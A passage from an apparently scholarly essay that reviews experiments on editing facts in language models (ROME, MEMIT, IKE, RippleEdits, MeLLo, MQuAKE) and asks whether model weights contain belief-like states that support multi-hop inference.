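A small model trained on invented symbols shows how such a mismatch could arise. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of single facts and some two-hop combinations. It then solved new combinations if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, but failed if that fact had appeared only by itself. For single facts, the lower layers did the whole lookup and the upper layers only turned the result into an output, so the upper layers never learned to look those facts up. The combinations failed because the middle entity became available only above the layers that stored the second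 fact. When the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, in effect running the same layers twice, the model solved the combinations it had failed before.

Shi looked for the mismatch in full-sized models after fine-tuning them on new facts. Suppose training has taught a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, and someone asks, "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" The model has to treat "the country she is a citizen of" as standing for Japan. Shi compared the activations at such phrases with those the original model produces when it reads the country's name in a sentence like "This is about Japan". Fine-tuning had not moved the activations at these phrases any closer to those for the new country's name, even though the models stated the new fact correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

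Shi then replaced the activation vector at that phrase in one middle layer with the one for "Japan". Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 55 per cent. The unedited model scored 51 per cent with its own facts. Substituting an unrelated entity gave at most 20 per cent. The model could therefore still take the second step, and the fault was in what fine-tuning had stored for the first.

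Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training objective that pulls the activations at the phrase towards those for the name. It uses no multi-hop questions. These are the percentages of the 213 questions that each model answered silently:

| Source of the first fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
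| Fine-tuning with LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

LEGIBLE facts are in the weights, like ordinary fine-tuned facts, yet the models used them in inference more often than their original facts. AlphaEdit, the editor that protects a sample of existing facts, scored 46 to 53 per cent on the same questions without any training aimed at drawing consequences. That is not far below the rate for original facts. But AlphaEdit scored only 2 to 12 per cent when the edited fact was the second step in a question, so that the edited subject was the middle entity.

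### The depth of an edit

One would expect that weakness from an edit in the early layers. He and colleagues measured the effect of depth directly by making ROME edits at different layers of GPT-J. When a user asks which country the tallest building in the world is in, the model has to retrieve the building's name and then its country. An edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain changes the second step, so it has to come after the layer where the model retrieves the name. An edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building changes the first step, so it has to come early enough to leave layers for the second.

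The results followed this pattern. The figures are percentages of two-hop questions answered correctly, from 240 questions that used the edited fact first and 359 that used it second:

| Edited layers | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 |

Late edits carry over less well than early ones even to rephrased direct questions, so the rise in the last column is steeper than it looks. The ratio of accuracy on two-hop questions to accuracy on rephrased direct questions was about seven times as high for an edit at layer 20 as for one at layer 5.

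An editor can't know whether a future question will use the fact first or second, so He and colleagues wrote the same fact into several layers between 5 and 20. The average of the two columns rose from 16.1 per cent with the fact in layer 5 alone to 31.6 per cent with six copies. All of the gain came from questions that used the edited fact second.

The copies also reduced how often GPT-J preferred the true answer on prompts about similar but unedited subjects, from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent, and made its writing far more repetitive. The model also tended to stop at the middle entity, answering "the Eiffel Tower" when asked for a country. Before editing, such answers replaced 3.2 per cent of the correct answers it would otherwise have given. That share rose to 29.8 per cent after one edit at layer 5 and 55.8 per cent after six copies.

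This damage makes the gain hard to interpret. When the edited fact is the second step, the right answer is the new object, "Spain" in the example. A model that now outputs "Spain" for many other buildings will get that question right even if it hasn't identified the tallest one. When the edited fact is the first step, the right answer is not in the edit, and on those questions six copies did slightly worse than one. The evidence from the single-layer results that depth matters is therefore stronger than the evidence from the six-layer results that extra copies restore inference.

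### The third premise

The control shows that the argument can't generalise from edited facts, the subject of premise 3, to everything in the weights. Models that chain only 30 per cent of their fine-tuned facts chain more than half of the facts they learned in ordinary training, on the same kind of question and with no help from the prompt. If an edited model answers "Sunak" when asked who is Prime Minister but can't answer "Akshata Murty" when asked who the Prime Minister's wife is, the edit may have put the new fact in the wrong layer or in a form that the second lookup can't use. This failure doesn't show that the model's unedited beliefs, if it has any, are outside the weights.

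The premise is also too broad a claim about edits. Models used AlphaEdit's new facts in inference almost as often as original ones when the new facts came first in the chain, and they used LEGIBLE's more often. Results for edited facts should be compared with the same model's results for its own facts, which are well short of 100 per cent. A score of 30 per cent against a baseline of 52 is a real shortfall, but the model is still drawing some inferences from the edited facts.

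The results on unedited facts give a better argument against beliefs in the weights than failed edits do, because they concern the facts that the conclusion is about. Stich's test requires that a belief be able to combine with almost any other. A model falls short if, without writing out its steps, it combines only half of the pairs of facts it knows, perhaps mostly those that its training text mentioned together. But this argument applies only to inference within a single pass. When the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment could write out their steps, they combined facts from their weights that they had never seen together.

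## In-context editing and the RippleEdits results

Models combine facts better when they write out the steps, because the names they write become part of the context. In-context editing puts the edited fact in the context from the start. Most of the evidence for Premise 2, that models draw inferences from facts stated in the context, comes from 2023 tests of this method.

### A new fact with worked examples

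Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, tried simply stating the new fact before the question. They used GPT-J and CounterFact, the data set of false facts on which Meng and colleagues had tested ROME. GPT-J usually gave the new answer, but it also applied the new fact where it didn't belong. For example, after reading that the Space Needle is in Paris, a model may put other Seattle landmarks there.

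Their method, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), puts 32 worked examples before the new fact. Each example contains a different new fact, a sentence to complete and the right completion. Copy examples repeat the sentence that states their fact. Update examples complete a paraphrase of that sentence with the new answer. Retain examples complete a sentence about a different subject with its original answer. IKE chooses examples that resemble the edit and puts the most similar ones closest to it.

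These are the results for GPT-J. The first two columns show how often it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the third shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar, unedited subjects. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Method | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Unedited subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
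| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |

ROME did slightly better overall. For unedited subjects, IKE left the model favouring the true answer over the new one more strongly, by 35.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.0 after ROME. IKE also suppressed the old fact less. The true answer about the edited subject lost more than half its probability in 50.5 per cent of cases with IKE and 99.3 per cent with ROME.

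Zheng and colleagues then removed one kind of example at a time. The score for unedited subjects fell from 77.0 to 11.5 without retain examples, and the score for paraphrases fell to 73.8 without update examples. Removing the copy examples made little difference, because a model can repeat a fact from its prompt without being shown how. The examples mainly teach the model where the fact applies. None of them shows a consequence of an edited fact, such as who the Prime Minister's wife is after the Prime Minister changes, and CounterFact doesn't test for consequences. IKE's scores therefore measure how well a model repeats a prompted fact and applies it only to the right subject, but not whether the model can reason from it.

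### Shorter prompts and fewer side effects

IKE's prompts are long, and every edit needs its own examples. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, replaced the examples with up to ten special non-word tokens before the new fact and up to ten after it. Training adjusts only these tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's bottom layer. It minimises the difference between the model's output probabilities with the prompt containing these tokens and those with the IKE prompt. For questions about unedited subjects, the target is the model's output without an edit.

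On facts outside the training set, the tokens did better than the examples they replaced. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on CounterFact rose from 89.1 with IKE to 93.9. Its score on unedited subjects rose from 73.8 to 84.0, close to the 85.5 it had with no edit. The average prompt shrank from 959 tokens to 58, and each answer took less than a fifth as long. Since the same few learned tokens work across new facts, IKE's examples must mostly provide general guidance on how to use a stated fact.

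The guidance becomes less effective when the prompt contains many edits. With 100 other edits between the relevant one and the question, Llama 3 8B still preferred the new answer on 98.8 per cent of paraphrases, but its score on unedited subjects fell from 90.2 to 74.8.

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to choose IKE's examples. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a program that learns how many examples each edit needs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this program earns its reward only for successful edits, so it learns to throw out the retain examples. Their own program picks examples of all three kinds one by one and decides when to stop. Its reward for a finished prompt is:

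r = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

R is 1 if the model gives the new answer. C₁ is 1 if the model fails on a paraphrase, and C₂ is 1 if it gets an unedited fact wrong. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two penalties. Training compares several prompts for the same edit and makes the choices that produced the better ones more likely.

Over five training runs with Llama-3.2-3B, the model preferred the true answer for an average of 63.4 per cent of unedited subjects, up from 41.0 per cent with the earlier program. Edit success rose from 87.1 to 91.1 per cent, and success on paraphrases fell from 79.1 to 77.7. The model was still wrong about more than a third of the unedited subjects. That is a poor result for a belief-like state too, since someone who learns that one building has moved doesn't conclude that its neighbours have moved too.

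### How later tokens read the fact

A fact in the prompt reaches the answer through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. (These keys and values are separate from the ones that ROME pairs in an MLP layer.) The layer compares the query of token i with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. It converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

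aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with m running from the first token to token i

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. The layer then combines the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to token i's stream. If the scaled product is 4 for the token "Sunak" and 0 for each of ten other tokens, "Sunak" gets a share of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 10), or about 85 per cent.

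Suppose the prompt is "Rishi Sunak is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom. The wife of the Prime Minister is". When the model processes the second "Prime Minister", an attention layer can pick out the same words in the first sentence, along with Sunak's name. The model then needs only one lookup in its weights, from Sunak to his wife.

Any later token can attend to the name in the prompt from the first layer onwards, however the question refers to the Prime Minister, whereas a ROME edit depends on the right key appearing at one layer.

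### The RippleEdits benchmark

Cohen and colleagues tested whether models reason from a fact given in the prompt. They dropped the examples and put a single sentence before the question, such as "Imagine that Rishi Sunak would have been the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom". They started with "Imagine" because an invented fact may contradict what the model has in its weights. They compared this prompt with weight editors on their benchmark, RippleEdits.

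RippleEdits judges an edit by six criteria. In Cohen and colleagues' main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

- Logical generalisation covers facts that follow from the meaning of the relation. Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince.
- Compositionality I combines the edit with a fact about the new object. The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
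- Compositionality II reaches the edited subject through another fact. The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should now include Carminowe.
- Subject aliasing uses another name for the subject. Prince Roger Nelson should have the new sibling too.
- Preservation concerns relations that can have several objects. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
- Relation specificity concerns other facts about the subject. Prince's mother should be the same as before.

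The benchmark contains 4,000 edits, with 19 to 27 questions per edit on average. Half of the edits, the Recent subset, are real facts added to Wikidata in the months after July 2022. The other half are false facts, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about subjects of frequently viewed Wikipedia pages. The researchers created these by replacing the object of a true fact with another of the same type, for instance by making London the capital of France.

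A filter then drops an edit if the model doesn't give the new answer when asked for it directly, and drops a question if the model lacked the other facts needed to answer it. For example, before asking about the siblings of someone whose mother had been changed by an edit, the researchers checked that the model could name the new mother's children. For LLaMA, 44 per cent of the questions in the Recent subset and 87 per cent in the Popular subset passed.

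The filter makes the test fairer to models that know little, but it also hides failures. On GPT-2 and GPT-J, no more than 20 per cent of the in-context edits were testable, so Cohen and colleagues reported no in-context scores for those models. Each method is also tested only on its own successful edits, so two methods may be tested on different questions.

### The 2023 results

The figures below are percentages from Cohen and colleagues. Each pair lists ROME's score first, then the score for the "Imagine that" prompt. GPT-3 has only the prompt score, because researchers could not edit its weights.

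| Model and subset | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Preservation | Relation specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, Recent | 27.2 / 48.3 | 54.3 / 29.0 | 69.4 / 62.2 | 98.9 / 100 | 98.4 / 99.4 | 80.3 / 80.7 | 71.4 / 69.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, Random | 61.6 / 78.6 | 49.4 / 90.0 | 57.1 / 55.6 | 100 / 100 | 30.8 / 100 | 50.7 / 61.9 | 58.3 / 81.0 |
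| GPT-NeoX, Popular | 36.4 / 37.5 | 29.4 / 92.4 | 41.6 / 40.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50.8 / 74.4 | 59.7 / 74.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, Recent | 16.7 / 59.6 | 47.8 / 74.8 | 50.0 / 85.0 | 93.6 / 100 | 97.6 / 99.5 | 59.3 / 77.9 | 60.8 / 82.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, Random | 54.3 / 71.1 | 35.5 / 73.8 | 49.5 / 80.3 | 96.0 / 100 | 17.8 / 100 | 38.9 / 69.6 | 48.7 / 82.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, Popular | 22.0 / 57.2 | 37.4 / 85.1 | 16.2 / 67.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 20.6 / 78.0 | 49.4 / 81.3 |
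| GPT-3, Recent | 33.3 | 100 | 91.3 | 100 | 100 | 73.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3, Random | 69.0 | 83.3 | 89.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3, Popular | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 | 100 | 83.8 | 77.7 |

The prompt's average score across the subsets was almost 12 points higher than ROME's on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 29 points higher on LLaMA. Three of the criteria in these averages don't test inference. Subject aliasing is close to a paraphrase test, and preservation and relation specificity test whether the model leaves other facts unchanged. On the other three criteria, the prompt led by 12 points on GPT-NeoX and 36 on LLaMA.

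On GPT-NeoX, ROME scored higher than in-context editing on Compositionality II in every subset, and on Compositionality I and the overall average in the Recent subset. On the older GPT-2 and GPT-J, weight editors averaged between 39 and 58 per cent. They scored especially poorly on logical generalisation when the subject was well known. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 per cent on this criterion in the Random subset but 5.5 per cent in the Popular one, perhaps because a popular subject has many more connected facts to change.

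The prompt also did worst on logical generalisation with GPT-3, scoring between 31 and 69 per cent. GPT-3 declined to answer 49 of 100 such questions, using phrases such as "unknown" or "a mystery", compared with 28 for LLaMA. More widely, among 200 failures of the prompt on LLaMA, 71 per cent were abstentions and 11 per cent gave the old answer. With ROME, the figures were 45 and 20.5 per cent.

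A model that abstains misses an inference, but abstaining may sometimes be reasonable, because an invented fact does not always determine what else would be true. In Cohen and colleagues' example, Prince's mother should stay the same when he gains a sibling, yet one of the logical rules they describe implies that siblings share a mother. A model that answers "unknown" to such a question has at least not given the old fact as its answer.

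### Newer models

The 2023 models are now very old, and later tests mostly agree with the result, but not on every model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, used the "Imagine that" prompt mainly on the Popular subset. It scored 82.0 per cent on Vicuna-7B, compared with 68.7 for ROME, but only 26.1 on GPT-J, compared with 48.4 for ROME. They then added five examples of reasoning through a chain of facts, such as going from the new fact that the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia to the name of Croatia's head of state. This raised the prompt's scores to 89.8 per cent on Vicuna-7B and 47.5 on GPT-J, so some of the original failures came from the models not working through the steps.

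Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, gave every method the same 100 edits and checked that each edit had been applied. Putting the new fact in the prompt came first on both models:

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.4 | 15.2 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| New fact in the prompt | 39.6 | 43.8 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME did no better than leaving the model unedited. Singh's result for GPT-J is the opposite of Zhao and colleagues'. Their figure for ROME is the same as the one Cohen and colleagues reported for the Popular subset. That figure counts only cases that passed the filter, which may account for part of the difference.

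Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, dropped the filter so that every method faced the same questions. They also noticed that many answers appear word for word in the edit. The new sibling's name is the answer to every Compositionality II question about Prince, for instance, so a model can score well by copying it. This was true of 1,373 of the 2,959 questions that tested whether an edit had taken effect. Separating these questions changes the picture considerably. The figures are percentages for Llama-3.2-1B:

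| Method | Answer stated in the edit | Answer not stated in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| MEMIT, better of two versions | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Further training of all weights on the new fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Further training taught the model only to repeat the new object. PropMEND also changes the weights, but it uses a second network trained to adjust each update so that the edited model can answer questions about consequences. It did as well as the prompt on the questions that require an inference. All the scores in the last column are low partly because, without the filter, many questions depend on obscure facts that such a small model had never learned.

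Weight editors have not performed much better on newer models. MEMIT scored 7 per cent on logical generalisation with GPT-J in 2023. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it scored 6 per cent with Qwen2.5 and 19 per cent with LLaMA-3, on edits from the Popular subset. The two newer scores are hard to compare with each other because 99 per cent of the edits passed the filter on Qwen2.5, but only 44 per cent did on LLaMA-3.

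Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested Qwen3-32B on realistic changes, such as a company's new chief executive. When they edited all the facts together with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the model recalled 90 to 97 per cent of them but correctly answered only 3 to 4 per cent of multi-hop questions when it did not write out its reasoning. AlphaEdit did far better in Shi's tests, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up. When Gao and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model on paraphrased questions about the new facts, it correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the multi-hop questions. The prompt's advantage over ROME and its successors is therefore well supported, at least on models of this size, but it does not extend to every way of changing weights.

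### Believing and supposing

The "Imagine that" prompt is an instruction to suppose that Sunak is Prime Minister, not an assertion that he is. People reason from what they suppose in much the same way as from what they believe, so a model that draws the right conclusion from this prompt may not believe the new fact.

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich describe the human case in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000). They cite an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie in which a child pretends to fill two toy cups with tea. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it and asks which cup is empty. Two-year-olds point to that one, although they can see that neither cup ever held any tea. Nichols and Stich propose that the mind keeps pretend premises in a separate store, a "possible world box", and that the same inference processes work on these premises as on beliefs.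 Pretend premises differ from beliefs in their other effects, since a child who believed the cup was full of tea would expect to get wet when it tipped over.

This is a problem for premise 1, which identifies belief-like states by whether they can be used in inference. Stich's own earlier test has the same problem, since a supposition can combine with almost any belief to yield a conclusion. A defender of the argument could count suppositions as belief-like because they play part of the role that beliefs play in reasoning, but this would make the argument's conclusion much less interesting. The conclusion would then be about where a model keeps the premises it is reasoning from, which may include things it does not treat as true.

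Models also reason from prompted facts without being told to imagine them, so that instruction is not what makes the facts propagate. In the PropMEND experiments, Liu and colleagues put the new fact before the question as a plain statement, and accuracy on questions that required an inference rose from 9.2 to 22.4 per cent.

Still, a plain statement can introduce a supposition too. Readers of novels follow the consequences of plain statements without believing them. A language model learns from a great deal of fiction, so it may treat a false sentence in its prompt as the premise of a story. Some evidence suggests that wording matters. When Wang and colleagues tried Cohen and colleagues' kind of prompt on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, the model preferred the new answer only 55.3 per cent of the time. When Youssef and colleagues used a plain statement, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer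 every time. But the two models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to wording. To tell belief from supposition, researchers need to test more than inference, for example whether a model keeps to the new fact when challenged.

Even supposing something requires beliefs to reason from. Someone who imagines Sunak as Prime Minister, and concludes that the Prime Minister's wife is Akshata Murty, must already believe that Sunak is married to her. In the editing experiments, the model gets the fact about Sunak's marriage from its weights, and the RippleEdits filter keeps only questions for which the model already had such facts. This stored fact contributes to the inference whether the prompted fact is a belief or a supposition, and if the prompted fact is a supposition, the stored one is the better candidate for a belief. Either way, the prompt's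 success on such questions counts against the claim that the weights contain no belief-like states.

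## Retrieval-based editing and the MeLLo results

A prompt can hold only a limited number of edits, and most edits are irrelevant to any given question, so retrieval-based editing keeps them in an external store and retrieves them only when they are needed. Multi-hop questions make retrieval difficult because the relevant edit may not resemble the question. Suppose the store also contained an edit giving Rishi Sunak a new wife. The question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" does not mention Sunak, so a search based on it could easily miss that edit.

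Zhong and colleagues designed MeLLo to deal with this and tested it on their own benchmark, MQuAKE. MeLLo has the model split the question into smaller ones and searches the store for each.

### How MeLLo answers a question

MeLLo's prompt contains worked examples of the procedure, which the model imitates. The store contains one sentence for each edit, such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak". The running example goes as follows:

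1. The model writes a subquestion, "Who is the British Prime Minister?"
2. It drafts an answer from its weights, "Boris Johnson".
3. The software pauses the model, compares the subquestion with every sentence in the store, and adds the most similar one to the text. Here that is the sentence about Sunak.
4. The model writes whether this sentence contradicts its draft. It does, so the model replaces "Boris Johnson" with "Rishi Sunak".
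5. The model writes the next subquestion, "Who is Rishi Sunak married to?", and drafts "Akshata Murty". The software again fetches the most similar edit, perhaps one about another politician's wife. That doesn't contradict the draft, so the model keeps it and gives it as the final answer.

The search always returns a sentence, even when the store contains no relevant one. The check in step 4 therefore has to separate relevant edits from irrelevant ones. Unedited facts, including Sunak's marriage, still come from the weights.

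### MQuAKE and its scores

Each instance in MQuAKE is a chain of two to four facts, at least one of them edited. GPT-3.5 wrote three wordings of a question about the end of each chain, and a method gets credit if the model answers any of them correctly. Most published tests use 3,000 instances with invented edits. Another 1,868 instances use real changes, like Sunak's appointment.

GPT-J correctly answered 40.5 per cent of the multi-hop questions before editing, 7.4 per cent after ROME and 7.0 per cent after MEMIT. The edits themselves had mostly worked, since the model recalled 88.3 per cent of them after ROME and 96.2 per cent after MEMIT. In a separate comparison, it correctly answered 38.9 per cent of the questions with MeLLo and 11.8 per cent with MEMIT.

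Those last two scores come from editing one instance at a time, so MeLLo's store never held more than a few sentences. With all 3,000 instances edited together, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2 per cent and MEMIT's to 5.4. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments*, attribute most of MeLLo's decline to the difficulty of finding the right edit among so many.

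### Writing out the steps after a weight edit

For single instances, MEMIT scored 7.0 per cent when the researchers prompted the model to answer at once and 11.8 per cent when they let it write out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helped ROME more, raising its score from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent. On two-hop questions the ROME-edited model reached 37.3 per cent, close to the 39.5 per cent that the unedited model scored with its original facts.

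MeLLo always writes out steps, so comparing it with an edited model's immediate answers changes both where the new fact is and whether the model writes out its reasoning. MeLLo leads ROME by 31.5 points when ROME answers immediately and by 19 points when both write out steps.

The result also counts against premise 3, that models do not draw inferences from facts edited into their weights. A ROME-edited model that writes "The Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak" and then works out who his wife is has used the edited fact as a premise. A defender of the argument could reply that the inference took place in the context, because the model had already written the fact there. That is true, but the premise came from the edited weights. The reply also applies to facts from ordinary training, which models likewise combine better when they write them out.

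Later tests disagree about how much the steps help. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, ran the comparison on Llama 3 8B, using a cleaned-up subset of MQuAKE. The table sets their percentages beside those for GPT-J, with one instance edited at a time:

| Model and method | Immediate answer | With written steps |
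|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 13.2 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 23.3 | 27.2 |

In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much better results by questioning edited models in an ordinary chat. They argue that older tests had models complete a sentence instead, which hid their ability to combine facts. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 100. After ROME edits, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55.0, Mistral-7B 64.6 and Qwen3.5-9B 65.8, while the unedited models averaged between 3 and 7.

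Most of Qwen's answers were either completely right (56.7 per cent) or completely wrong (24.2 per cent). It reasoned step by step in 81.3 per cent of the correct ones without being asked to. These questions come from a different benchmark and are probably easier than MQuAKE's, which chain up to four facts and often involve several edits.

Letting models reason in writing can also change which editing method looks best. *K-Edit* (2025) reports a large improvement on immediate multi-hop answers, but a score similar to ROME's when models reason in writing. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that its method, which keeps edits in a separate "conditional memory", was no better than fine-tuning on immediate answers, but nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when models wrote out their steps.

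### Corrections to the benchmark

*MQuAKE* built each instance separately, and some of the edits conflict. If one instance makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, the right answer changes for any other instance that depends on his citizenship. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepEdit* that when all 3,000 instances are edited together, edits from other instances make the recorded answer wrong in 998 of them. They removed these to make a smaller set, MQuAKE-2002, and collected 429 difficult instances with four edits each as MQuAKE-hard.

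Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark more fully in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. In 672 of the 3,000 instances, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One question asks which religion Albert Mohler follows, but the chain is about his employer's religion. Two edits contradict each other, with one giving the Ford Mustang to Nintendo and the other giving it to Fiat. The researchers rewrote the questions and made the software hide any edit that conflicts with the instance being tested.

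A method that correctly applied an edit from another instance would have lost marks, so the conflicts most lowered the scores of methods that were good at finding edits. With 1,000 instances edited, MeLLo's score on Vicuna-7B rose only from 14.4 to 14.6 per cent after the corrections. GWalk, the audit team's own method, stores edits as a graph of triples instead of sentences, and its score rose from 36.1 to 57.4 per cent.

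Zhong and colleagues also issued a corrected version of their results. The original paper gave GPT-J 43.4 per cent before editing and 7.6 per cent after ROME, close to the corrected figures. MeLLo's scores changed much more, rising from 20.3 to 38.9 per cent for single instances and from 9.8 to 14.2 per cent for all 3,000. Chen and colleagues still list the older scores. Conflicts between instances can't explain the rise for single instances, because the store then contains only one instance's edits. Easier questions are not an obvious explanation either, because MEMIT's score under the same conditions fell from 12.3 to 11.8. The size of MeLLo's lead on single instances is therefore less certain than the lead itself.

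### When the model skips an edit

MeLLo can fail even when the store contains the right fact. Suppose the model doesn't split the running example, writes "Who is the British Prime Minister's wife?" as its first subquestion, and drafts the answer "Carrie Johnson". The software may well fetch the sentence about Sunak, but that sentence doesn't mention anyone's wife, so the model may find no contradiction and keep its draft. To notice the conflict, it would have to infer from the change of Prime Minister that the answer has changed too, and the procedure was meant to break that inference into easier steps.

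Liu and colleagues call this edit skipping. It can also happen when a subquestion is too narrow. In one of their examples, an edit moves Los Angeles to Asia, but the model generates a subquestion about which state Los Angeles is in and never uses the edit.

Wang and colleagues give a case in which MeLLo retrieves a relevant edit but still answers incorrectly. The question is on which continent the author of *1984* died, and the edits place George Orwell's death in Bucharest and Bucharest in North America. The model generates a subquestion about the continent where Orwell died and drafts the answer "Europe". The software then retrieves the edit about Orwell's death in Bucharest. The model still places Bucharest in Europe, so it keeps its draft and never generates a subquestion about where Bucharest is.

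Liu and colleagues' remedy, IRAKE, searches the store of edits before splitting the question. The model picks the most useful edit from the results, and the software guides the split by showing the model the simple question that this edit answers, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?" The software withholds the edited fact at this stage because a statement that contradicts what the model has learned might disrupt its reasoning. IRAKE also shows the model how it solved a similar question, and tries an unguided split if the guided one finds no edit.

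Liu and colleagues scored the reasoning as well as the answers, using a measure from *PokeMQA* (2023) that requires every intermediate answer to match the expected chain. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE-2002:

| Method | Answer correct, one instance | Whole chain correct, one instance | Answer correct, all instances | Whole chain correct, all instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 36.6 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 7.3 |
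| DeepEdit | 40.2 | 12.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| PokeMQA | 48.2 | 33.6 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| IRAKE | 65.3 | 46.3 | 55.2 | 44.8 |

Without guidance from the edits, IRAKE's score for single instances fell from 65.3 to 43.4 per cent, so bad splits seem to account for many of the failures.

With MeLLo, fewer than a third of the correct answers on single instances came with a correct chain, and about half did when all the instances were edited together. The measure is strict, and some of the other correct answers may have come by a different but valid route. Others may be lucky guesses, which are not rare when the answer is a continent. *Reason-KE++* (2025) similarly complains that split-and-search methods in general do little to prevent shortcuts in the intermediate steps. A correct final answer from MeLLo is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred it from the edit.

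### The fact, the steps and the check

MeLLo helps the model by putting the new fact into the context, getting the model to split the question into subquestions, and making it check each draft answer against the stored edits. Only the first bears directly on whether models reason better from facts in the context than from facts in the weights.

A recent model may need only the edited facts in its prompt. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, tested Qwen3-8B on 600 MQuAKE questions. With notes of the edited facts in the prompt and no further help, it answered 69.0 per cent correctly. With a ROME-style weight edit instead, it answered 5.5 per cent correctly, and with neither, 2.8 per cent. This supports the claim that models reason better from facts in the prompt than from facts edited into their weights. But with both the notes and the weight edit, the model answered 76.8 per cent correctly,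 so the edit added almost eight points to the score with notes, though it had little effect alone.

The procedure helped older models more. In Wang and colleagues' tests, with edits from 100 instances active at once, GPT-3.5 answered 16.1 per cent of the questions correctly when the new facts were added to its prompt and 29.9 per cent with MeLLo. The gain was smaller for Llama 2 7B, from 12.9 to 16.3 per cent. Both methods supply the facts as text, so MeLLo's gains here come from the combination of splitting questions, searching for facts and checking answers against them.

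There is less evidence about the check alone. DeepEdit has a similar check, a rule that no reasoning step may conflict with a stored edit, and removing it lowered accuracy from 49.1 to 45.2 per cent. The check also has to reject irrelevant edits. When the store contained only edits irrelevant to the questions, GPT-3.5 scored 54.2 per cent with MeLLo and 55.7 without it, so the irrelevant edits did little harm in that test.

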